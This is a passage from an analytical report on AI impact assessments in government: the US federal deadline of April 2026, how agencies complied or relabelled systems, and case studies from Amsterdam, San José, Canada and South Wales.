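The city could reduce the uncertainty by requiring employers to file a short statement on whether they use a hiring tool and, if so, why they think the law does or doesn't cover it. Inspectors could check a random sample of the claimed exemptions. This would take employers little time, and false statements would be easier to punish than missing web pages.

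### Harm that the counts do not reach

Canada's register has a field for the results a department expects from a system, but none for complaints or wrong decisions. Dutch auditors found weak controls and missing bias checks but didn't count the people who received a wrong decision. New York's impact ratios come closer to measuring effects on people because they show whom a tool selects, but they don't identify the qualified people it rejected. An employer can also post the same ratio every year without improving anything.

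Auditors often check grants by examining the files for a random sample of payments, and an audit office could measure harm the same way. At the welfare office, auditors could take a random sample of 300 withheld payments, find out how many of the applicants had told the truth, and ask those applicants how the delay had affected them. If 135 had told the truth and 27 of them had missed a rent payment because of the delay, the auditors could estimate that 9% of withheld payments cause an honest applicant to miss the rent. At 1,000 investigations a month, that would be about 90 people.

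To find out whether assessments reduce this number, the auditors would also need a comparison group. The Dutch government has both assessed and unassessed systems, so the auditors could pair similar ones, such as two benefit-checking models where only one was assessed, and record the errors of both before and after the assessment.

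## The United States federal deadline of April 2026

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply a set of safeguards, including an impact assessment, to every high-impact AI system or stop using it. Agencies stopped using several systems around that date, but they also relabelled others so that the rule no longer applied. They rarely explained either kind of change publicly.

### What agencies had to do

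The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued the rule in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, health or access to government services. The memorandum also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, such as identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and detecting attempted fraud against government services. A federal version of the welfare model would be on this list.

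Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and collect feedback. The impact assessment must include:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model
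- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigations
- a schedule for reassessment
- costs and expected savings
- the findings of an independent review
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

The independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have helped develop the system. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments. This goes further than Microsoft's template, which doesn't require anyone to state that the remaining harms are acceptable. If people later lost their homes because of the welfare model, an investigator could ask a named official why they had signed. But the reviewer may report to the same director as the developers, and the official can sign despite the reviewer's objections.

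The memorandum also directs agencies to stop using AI if they can't properly mitigate its risks. It doesn't define "properly", so each agency decides when a risk is too great.

An agency has two ways to keep a high-impact system running without all the safeguards. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

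### What changed from the 2024 rule

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two. Both require testing, an impact assessment and staff training. M-24-10 also required agencies to notify the public in plain language and, for AI that affects rights, to tell affected people and let them opt out. It assigned the independent review to the chief AI officer or an advisory board, whereas any uninvolved employee can now do it. M-25-21 added the cost analysis, the signature and the exemption for pilots.

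According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the new memorandum also doesn't repeat the explicit requirement to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups. An agency could therefore report the welfare model's overall error rate and never discover that most of its flags on self-employed applicants were wrong.

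The 2024 memorandum already required agencies, from December 2024, to stop using AI that they couldn't bring into compliance. Agencies therefore had about two years to prepare for the April 2026 deadline, and some may have dropped their worst systems before the first deadline. A comparison of the months before and after April 2026 would miss those cases.

### What agencies did

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table sorts the main responses from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some agencies appear more than once.

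| Response | What agencies did |
|---|---|
| Reported compliance | Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in nine fields on safeguards for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses; Labor reported that its one high-impact use complied |
| Partial compliance | NASA had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use; State listed no appeal process for its two; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not met all the requirements for its one deployed use |
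| Withdrawal | VA retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment; Labor paused or discontinued an unstated number; NASA removed uses that did not comply; State retired a pilot |
| Reclassification | Energy removed the high-impact label from two deployed uses, and the EPA from one |
| Silence | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered nor posted an update |

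Partial compliance is the most puzzling response, because the rule requires an agency that has not finished its safeguards to stop using the system, obtain a waiver or run it as a certified pilot. Yet FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The one it describes excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, and the Energy Department did not classify that tool as high-impact.

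Homeland Security may have done the work without publishing it, since it had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, replied that the department had known about the deadline for a year. Both points are fair, but neither shows whether the department's systems had the required safeguards.

VA's response matters most because the department has nearly half of the federal government's high-impact uses. If the 90 deployed uses are those that remained, it withdrew about 4% of the total. The nine fields record which safeguards VA reported, not how well they work. They also exclude tools that VA never labelled as high-impact. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that VA's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the department, found clinical staff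 using two AI chat tools without proper safeguards. VA had no process for identifying records written with AI, so it could not check them for mistakes. The inspector general recommended that VA evaluate the tools as high-impact.

One of the two tools was Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The Energy Department's two relabelled uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were also Copilot products. The department may have been right to relabel them if laboratory staff use them to draft emails, but a doctor could use similar software to summarise a patient's history. The correct label for a general-purpose tool therefore depends on how people use it, and that can change without any update to the software or the inventory.

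### How relabelling affects the compliance rate

Reclassification can make compliance look complete. Suppose an agency has 100 high-impact systems in January. By April, it has put all the safeguards in place for 70, withdrawn 10 and relabelled 20 as not high-impact. Its new inventory lists 70 high-impact systems, all compliant. But the 20 relabelled systems are still running, and the safeguards are no longer required for them. Researchers can avoid this mistake by tracking every system that was labelled high-impact in January, even if the agency later relabels it.

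The high-impact label covers a small part of the federal government's AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* lists 3,611 uses, of which 445 (12%) were high-impact, including 215 at VA. The count excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies but includes projects that agencies were still developing or had already retired.

The riskier categories made up roughly 16% of reported uses in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, or about 13% according to the CIO Council's official summary, *AI in Action*. In the 2025 inventory, 12% of uses were high-impact, or about 14% without NASA. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, mostly because it began to report research projects. The fall in the high-risk share therefore doesn't prove that agencies were hiding risky systems.

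Agencies also reported 110 uses that fell into a presumed high-impact category but that they had decided were not high-impact. Homeland Security's inventory, described in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), had 46 of these exempted uses and 51 high-impact ones. If that inventory is comparable with the government-wide one, the rest of the government had 64 exempted uses and 394 high-impact ones. Homeland Security therefore exempted about 47% of the uses in these two groups, compared with 14% elsewhere. The gap could reflect a different mix of systems, but an auditor could sensibly start there.

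### The dispute over "principal basis"

Many agencies justified these exemptions by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that this definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argued that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis when a person also takes part. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is closer to Canada's rule. Langevin notes that the 2024 memorandum had already used the phrase "principal basis" to define AI that affects rights.

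A broader test could require a full impact assessment for a spelling checker that an official uses when writing a refusal letter, leaving staff less time to assess the systems that could do serious harm. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, raised a similar concern in August 2026 because it believed that some agencies had been too cautious. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that the office told agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, generally aren't high-impact.

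Its reasoning is that AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. The official's own review has to justify the decision, so a signature alone isn't enough. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates is still likely to strongly influence who gets the job.

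The personnel office's test is reasonable for the candidates an official reviews. But if an AI tool recommends 20 of 400 applicants and the official carefully studies only those 20, the tool's output is the only basis for rejecting the other 380. The welfare model has the same problem at an earlier stage. An investigator eventually makes an independent decision about each flagged application, but the ranking alone delays payment.

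The test also assumes that officials review the evidence independently. To check this, an agency would have to monitor how often officials disagree with the tool, but the memorandum no longer requires monitoring once the agency decides that the tool isn't high-impact. An agency can therefore use the claim of human review to avoid collecting the evidence that would test it. Requiring a short trial of each exempted tool, in which some officials decide without seeing its recommendation, would help.

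### What auditors and a records request found

USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that the Department of Agriculture had not properly determined which of its AI systems were high-impact. Inspectors selected eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested a significant effect on rights, services or safety. The department's technology office had not carried out or documented the required reviews. The inspectors judged the department non-compliant with the April deadline and attributed this to its decision to put AI adoption ahead of governance and security.

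The inspectors also found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without the security authorisation that its own rules require. The department agreed to introduce OMB's impact assessment template for all its AI uses by the end of September 2026. The inspectors made four recommendations, but did not tell the department to switch off the unreviewed systems in the meantime, although the memorandum requires agencies to discontinue high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

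The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) missed the deadline too. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. Of the five use cases the auditors examined, only one had documents describing how staff tested the data. Managers said that staff had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. That may be true, but the official who accepts the risk can't judge a test without a record of it.

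The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Any use without an assessment should have stopped at the deadline unless it had a waiver or a pilot certificate. The IRS seems to have set a new deadline instead of shutting these uses down.

A lack of staff may be part of the explanation. *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the IRS research group responsible for much of this work had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. GAO also found that the agency's inventory was missing several AI tools contracted to help build criminal cases. An agency can't assess a tool under this rule if the officials in charge don't know it exists.

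In March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and the Free Information Group asked the EPA for records about its use of AI. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), the agency found final impact assessments for its high-impact tools but withheld them under a legal privilege that protects internal advice. The groups announced an appeal in September.

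Some confidentiality may let staff write more honestly about a system's faults. But the EPA's refusal prevents anyone outside the agency from checking whether the assessments identified a harm or led to a change. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that a presumed high-impact use is exempt, but it doesn't require the same for the assessments themselves. Publishing the mitigations and the independent reviewer's main concerns would be a reasonable compromise.

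### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security posted its updated inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. The department had filled in most of the fields on safeguards, but had also changed the status of several important systems:

| System | Change | Published reason |
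|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on travellers' own mobile devices | No longer high-impact; safeguard answers deleted | None |
| Consular database with facial recognition | No longer high-impact | It works as a search function and is not a principal basis for decisions |
| Licence plate capture and analysis | Moved back to a pilot; safeguard answers deleted | None |
| "Hurricane Score", which rated the risk that immigrants would abscond | Retired | None |
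| Résumé screening for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Retired | None |
| "Answer Engine", an airport screening tool | Became high-impact | None |

The licence plate tool shows why the pilot exemption needs checking. ICE had been using it since September 2025, and calling it a pilot doesn't by itself reduce the number of cars it tracks. The exemption would be justified if ICE had also limited the tool to, say, one city for three months, but the inventory contains no explanation for the change. The relabelling of "Answer Engine" went in the other direction, so the department didn't use reclassification only to avoid duties.

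Even a completed inventory field may reveal little. ICE's Mobile Fortify app identifies people by their faces or fingerprints, and agents have used it since May 2025. In January 2026, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or set up an appeal process. By June, the inventory listed the app's monitoring as sufficient but gave no results or error rate, according to EconoTimes. ICE also reported that it doesn't test the matching models, which another part of the department runs.

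GAO had found in February that the department's January inventory contained the required information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency. These judgements are partly compatible, since GAO's finding covered only whether the information was present.

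Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that in October the department also gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the prohibitions. If the officer uses this power often, waivers could become a more common response than they were in April.

### Whether the deadline caused the withdrawals

Labor and NASA provide the most direct evidence of an effect. Both stated that they had stopped or removed uses that didn't meet the requirements. Neither agency identified those uses in its statement or explained which requirement they failed. Labor's earlier inventory had no risk levels, so outsiders can't work out which high-impact uses disappeared.

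A rule like this can end the use of a system in two ways. An assessment might reveal a serious harm that the agency can't mitigate, or the staff might run out of time to complete the paperwork. In the second case, the content of the assessment has no effect, so the agency could drop a harmless system. No agency has published an example of the first case, though the EPA's withheld assessments, or those at VA, might contain one.

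As the Dutch inquiry showed, governments also retire AI for reasons unrelated to harm. About 9% of the uses in OMB's 2025 inventory had already ended. A researcher trying to detect an effect of the deadline would have to show that agencies withdrew high-impact systems at a higher rate than other systems.

Homeland Security's records allow a rough version of this comparison. Between January and July, the department retired 3 of 51 high-impact uses (6%) and 1 of 154 other uses (0.6%), based on the January totals. If it had chosen these four at random, at least three would have been high-impact about 5% of the time. That probability rises to about 10% if a deleted entry for "AskTSA", a customer service tool that was not high-impact, was also a retirement.

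This is weak evidence that the deadline mattered. High-impact tools also attract more criticism, which could explain the same pattern. In January, NBC News reported that an error in an AI résumé screening tool had sent ICE recruits to offices without training. It isn't clear that this was the tool ICE later retired, but bad publicity is a plausible reason to drop one. Inventory dates are also unreliable. In January, ICE listed a translation tool as not yet deployed, but in July it stated that the tool had been in use since June 2025.

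OMB could improve the evidence with little effort by requiring agencies to give a date and a reason for every withdrawal and relabelling. In a useful entry, an agency might report that the independent reviewer found too many false matches and that the agency stopped using the system the following week. This would still be the agency's own account, but investigators could compare it with the signed assessment.

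Showing that a withdrawal reduced harm would be harder. One of Homeland Security's three retired high-impact tools helped the Coast Guard detect people in distress in the water. If nothing equally good replaced it, its withdrawal could lead to deaths. Ending the Hurricane Score might help immigrants whom it wrongly rated as likely to flee, but officers still have to judge that risk, and without the score their judgements could be fairer or harsher. The inventories don't record how many people any of these systems harmed, before or after the deadline.

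## Single systems followed from assessment to deployment

US agencies withdrew several AI systems around the April 2026 deadline but rarely explained why. For a few systems elsewhere, journalists, researchers or judges have obtained enough records to trace what an assessment found and what the organisation did next. They usually investigated because something notable had happened, so these cases show what an assessment can lead to but not how often.

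### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's Smart Check closely resembled the welfare model in the earlier examples. When someone in the city applies for benefits, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. These investigations can delay payments, and more than half find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, and hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors.

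The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that let staff see how each characteristic affected the score.

According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch public Algorithm Register, the city assessed the system's effects on data protection and human rights and completed a separate AI impact assessment. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

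In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and people who represent them, told the city to stop the project. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to score every applicant. In response, the developers removed age and some other variables from the model but continued with the project.

In 2022, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account from a newsroom that worked on the investigation, gives these figures for the original model:

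| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags on the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. By the last measure, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags on them were more often wrong. The two measures gave opposite results because the data contained a higher share of problem applications among non-Dutch applicants. When groups differ in this way, a model that equalises one of these measures will usually leave a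 gap in another.

The city's choice was reasonable but political. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said that questions such as what counts as bias are "something you cannot put into a checkbox". The council learned about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

To correct the model, the developers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, depending on nationality. Afterwards, people with Western and non-Western nationalities were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened as a result of the correction. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women. The result for parents supports his broader argument that correcting bias between one pair of groups doesn't correct it between others.

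The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023, and its flags could now lead to investigations. The model increased the number of investigations instead of reducing it, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The bias also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

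One likely reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, a much higher share than among ordinary applicants. Suppose a model flags 70% of problem applications and 30% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 applications have problems, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly. If only 7% do, it flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly. The share of flags that are wrong would rise from 30% to 85%, even though the model would be just as good at telling the two kinds of application apart.

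The city reported on its research platform Openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' conflicting account of performance is more convincing because they published the figures behind it. However, the sources disagree on whether caseworkers also screened the pilot applications. If they didn't, any comparison between the model and caseworkers depends on older cases.

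"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap of about 22%. Even if the model treated men and women equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of bias if there were more wrong flags in both groups.

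In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council agreed with the alderman's decision the following April. The city's conditions allowed the project to continue only if the city was certain that the model did not discriminate unintentionally. Most assessment forms lack a stopping condition of this kind, but no model or caseworker could meet this one. A condition that set a maximum gap between groups and a minimum number of cases would have been easier to apply.

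Politics also seems to have influenced the decision. Groot Wassink told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm. The Dutch cabinet had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefits fraud. An alderman in a country without that history might have granted the extra year.

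Lighthouse Reports published data on the pilot's wrong flags, but the data don't show how the investigations affected honest applicants, for example by delaying their payments. Stopping the pilot spared later applicants from the model's mistakes, but the city returned to caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own tests. It's therefore unclear whether fewer people have been needlessly investigated since. In the City of Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a trial of random checks alongside those based on suspicion, to find out whether bias influences investigations. The random checks would also have been a good benchmark for Smart Check.

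The city could have kept testing the model without exposing anyone to it by scoring applications in the background, as it had in 2022. This would have helped answer whether the model was fairer than the caseworkers it was meant to replace, though it would not have satisfied de Zwart or the Participation Council, who objected to profiling applicants at all.

The public register is an unreliable source on what happened with Smart Check. Its entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff.

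### San José's street cameras

In December 2023, San José, California, began driving a car with cameras through one district to test AI software from four companies. The software looked for potholes, rubbish and other hazards, and for cars and recreational vehicles (RVs) in which people were living. Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* reported in 2024 that the software identified lived-in RVs with about 70% accuracy, but lived-in cars with only 10% to 15% accuracy.

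Officials said they wanted to know where to send outreach teams. The city was also preparing to ban RVs near schools and create new tow-away zones, so the same information could have helped it remove people's homes.

The city's digital privacy office was already working on an impact assessment with Data & Society, a non-profit research institute. Unlike Canada's AIA or Microsoft's template, this assessment consisted largely of discussions with local people, especially those working for immigrant rights. The city itself contacted groups representing homeless people. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents feared the city would use the system to punish people instead of helping them find housing. Participants also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents, which no change to the software could address.

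While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* reported on the pilot and its search for lived-in vehicles. The article provoked a strong public reaction, and the city responded by dropping the riskiest parts of the pilot and concentrating on road safety. Young and Kneese say the article raised many of the same concerns as the assessment but did more to make the city act. Their account is fairly credible because they work for the institute that ran the assessment and have no obvious reason to play down its influence.

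The assessment may still have influenced what the city did instead, since residents had named road safety as a priority. The city might have dropped the search for lived-in vehicles anyway after reading the finished assessment, but the article appeared first, so nobody can know.

The change may not have been complete. GZERO Media's *Can AI fix your city?* reported that officials had scrapped plans to collect data on vehicles used as shelters. But the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among the pilot's targets, although that may only describe the original plan. The city's chief information officer said in 2024 that his department was not sharing information with the police during the pilot, but the city's data rules for the pilot allow police to request stored footage.

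The road safety system seems to work well. The city reported that the system identified potholes with 97% accuracy and rubbish with 88%. In the second phase, it found nearly 70% of problems before residents reported them, according to StateScoop. These figures don't show whether the change protected homeless people. There is no public count of vehicles the city towed because of the pilot, and the city can still tow RVs under its parking rules without AI. Dropping the search also ended any chance of using it to direct outreach teams to people who wanted help.

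Young and Kneese recommend that future assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, publish early findings and build links with journalists. City staff told Young and Kneese that an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. But working with journalists could make it harder to study a system, because assessors usually need the organisation's cooperation, and a city may refuse them access if it expects them to brief reporters.

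The San José assessment was one of three pilots. The others covered support for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa and a wellness company in San Francisco. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* concludes that findings have influence when news coverage or a legal requirement backs them. The institute has since published the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) with the GovAI Coalition to help government staff consult residents before adopting a system. Changes should be easier to make at that stage, but city leaders can still ignore the residents.

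### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort overseas applications for visitor visas by complexity. For some straightforward applications, the system also automatically approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer then checks for other reasons to keep the person out, such as a criminal record. Only officers can refuse an application.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the system's published AIA and its expert review with what applicants wrote online. The AIA placed the system at Level II, and the department rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" because, it said, the model only sorts applications and makes positive decisions. The department also reported that officers don't see the sorting rules, so the model can't directly influence their judgement. An officer who receives only complex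 applications could still guess that the model found something unusual about them.

The National Research Council, a federal research agency, carried out the expert review. It found that the model was a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple tests that people can follow. The reviewers called the department's approach "excellent, simple and clear" and endorsed retraining the model every three months. They also recommended trying more complicated types of model, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

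This is a good reason to reject a reviewer's advice, but the explanation is mainly available to officials. The AIA does not detail which characteristics the model uses or how sorting affects an application's outcome. The department reported having bias tests and logs of changes and overrides, but many of these records are not public.

To learn about applicants' experiences, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Only about 5% concerned visitor visas. In those posts, people tried to work out why officers had refused them and how much money or evidence would have been enough. One described a friend who had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour stopover but was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds. Another, who was pregnant, wanted her parents to come for the birth and worried that a second refusal would hurt their chances later.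 Others compared waiting times, and one noted that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

Das and colleagues argue that the AIA doesn't adequately capture harms like these, especially the effects of waiting. They are right that a long wait can matter as much as a refusal if a visa arrives after the birth. But their study can't show that the model caused these harms, because applicants didn't know how the model had sorted them, officers made the refusals, and people who get a visa quickly have less reason to post about it. The "little to no impact" rating could be correct if the same people would have waited as long without the model, but the department hasn't published the figures that would support it.

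A system that only makes positive decisions can still affect how long other applicants wait. Suppose it automatically finds 400 of every 1,000 applicants eligible. If the department keeps the same number of officers on applications, the other 600 should get faster decisions too. If it moves officers to other work, those 600 may wait as long as before or longer. The department could show which has happened by publishing waiting times and refusal rates for each group and nationality, before and after it introduced the model.

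The public record does not show that the AIA led the department to restrict or withdraw the system. The AIA may have led to some of the safeguards, such as the ban on automatic refusals, but the department could have planned these before completing the form.

Publishing an AIA also helps lawyers, even if the assessment never changed the system. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in Vancouver, has analysed the department's AIAs on his blog to explain to applicants and other lawyers how its triage works. A lawyer whose client has received a generic refusal can learn from the AIA that a model may have sorted the application and that the department has promised that an officer makes every refusal. The lawyer can then request the officer's notes and look for evidence that someone considered the client's documents. If the notes contradict the department's promise, the lawyer can raise this in court.

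How well this works depends on what the AIA discloses. A lawyer can't argue that the model relied unfairly on a client's nationality without knowing whether the model uses nationality. Applicants who have no lawyer, or who can't afford to challenge a visitor visa refusal in court, may not benefit.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned the faces of people in public places, and software compared them with a watchlist. If the software reported a match, an officer checked it before deciding whether to stop the person. If there was no match, the system automatically deleted the person's facial data.

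UK law required the force to complete a data protection impact assessment, which covers the risks of using people's personal data. The force did so, and in 2019 a lower court found the assessment adequate. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, appealed the ruling. The cameras had probably scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's data protection impact assessment for live facial recognition was deficient. The court was mainly concerned that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The assessment had wrongly treated this use as compatible with the right to privacy, so it failed to assess the risks properly or set out measures to deal with them. Counting completed assessments would not have revealed this failure to recognise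 the problem.

The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges held that the force had a duty to investigate, but did not find that the software was biased. An organisation that buys AI can't use the vendor's secrecy as an excuse for failing to check for bias.

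But the court accepted that the force's use of the cameras on the two occasions had been proportionate, and it did not ban facial recognition, so the force could resume once it had corrected its policies and paperwork. The force did not appeal. It revised its rules and, with London's Metropolitan Police, commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory. The results, published in 2023, showed no significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at the setting the police were using, though at lower settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often. In May 2023, South Wales Police used live facial recognition in Cardiff when Beyoncé performed there.

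The ruling therefore changed how the force used the system and led it to gather evidence it should have had at the start. It is less clear whether this reduced harm. At a football final in Cardiff in 2017, 2,297 of the software's 2,470 alerts were wrong. Later software made far fewer mistakes, but newer technology could explain much of that improvement. Whether the police should scan crowds also depends on more than accuracy. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites audits of police facial recognition in which systems could meet technical criteria and still fail wider social requirements.

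### What gave the assessments force

The four organisations all carried out assessments, but each made its main decision for a different reason.

| System | Main pressure on the decision | What the organisation did | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | A live test and an alderman who could refuse | Stopped the model | Whether caseworkers now wrongly investigate fewer people |
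| San José's cameras | News coverage during the assessment | Moved the focus to road safety | Whether homeless people lost fewer vehicles |
| Canada's visa triage | No comparable outside pressure | Kept the model | Whether the model affects waiting times or refusals |
| South Wales facial recognition | A court ruling | Revised its rules, tested for bias and resumed use | How many people officers wrongly stopped before and after |

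In Amsterdam, the live test and the alderman probably both helped stop the project. Before the test, the corrected model looked fairer and more accurate than caseworkers, so the alderman had little evidence for refusing it. After the test, the project team still wanted to continue, so the results alone would not have stopped the project. Other organisations could copy this arrangement by giving the final decision to someone who doesn't depend on the project's success, and by giving that person results from a test on real cases that doesn't affect the people involved.

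Publicity worked quickly in San José, but systems that are easy to describe and alarming to read about are more likely to get it. A newspaper can interest readers in cameras used to look for people living in their cars much more easily than in a model that makes some visa applicants wait three months longer.

Courts can make an organisation do more than it wants to, but they are slow. Bridges first encountered the cameras in December 2017 and won his appeal in August 2020. He could find out about the cameras because the police used them in public, but a visa applicant may never learn that a model sorted their application. This is another reason to publish assessments and tell people when a system has affected their case.

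The assessments still mattered despite these pressures, because an organisation that had recorded nothing would have been harder to challenge. Officials in Amsterdam could compare the pilot with the bias tests, San José residents had already suggested a safer use for the cameras, and the judges in the South Wales case had a written assessment to examine.

How these cases became known also affects what can be concluded from them. Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for similar records in other investigations, but Amsterdam released its files immediately and later ran the journalists' tests on its own data. A city that open is probably also more willing than most to stop a failing project. The cases also leave out systems that organisations quietly improved after an assessment and harmful systems that nobody investigated.

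Researchers could avoid much of this problem by choosing systems when their assessments are published, before anyone knows how the systems will turn out. Canada has published at least 24 AIAs, few enough for a small team to follow all of them. For each system, the team could record what the department changed before launch and, a year after launch, interview a random sample of the people affected.

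## Evidence from environmental review, privacy, software and surgery

Other fields used impact assessments, maturity models and checklists before AI did, and researchers in those fields have had decades to study them. Those researchers' findings are useful for AI only if the reasons a tool worked or failed in their field also apply to AI systems.

### Environmental review

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency usually starts with a short assessment of a project it plans, funds or permits. If it expects more than minimal effects, it must write a full environmental impact statement. *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* (Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, 2019) describes the next steps. The agency publishes a draft that compares several alternatives, and the public typically has 45 days to comment. The agency must respond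 to the comments in the final statement. It then waits, usually 30 days, before publishing its decision and the mitigations it will carry out.

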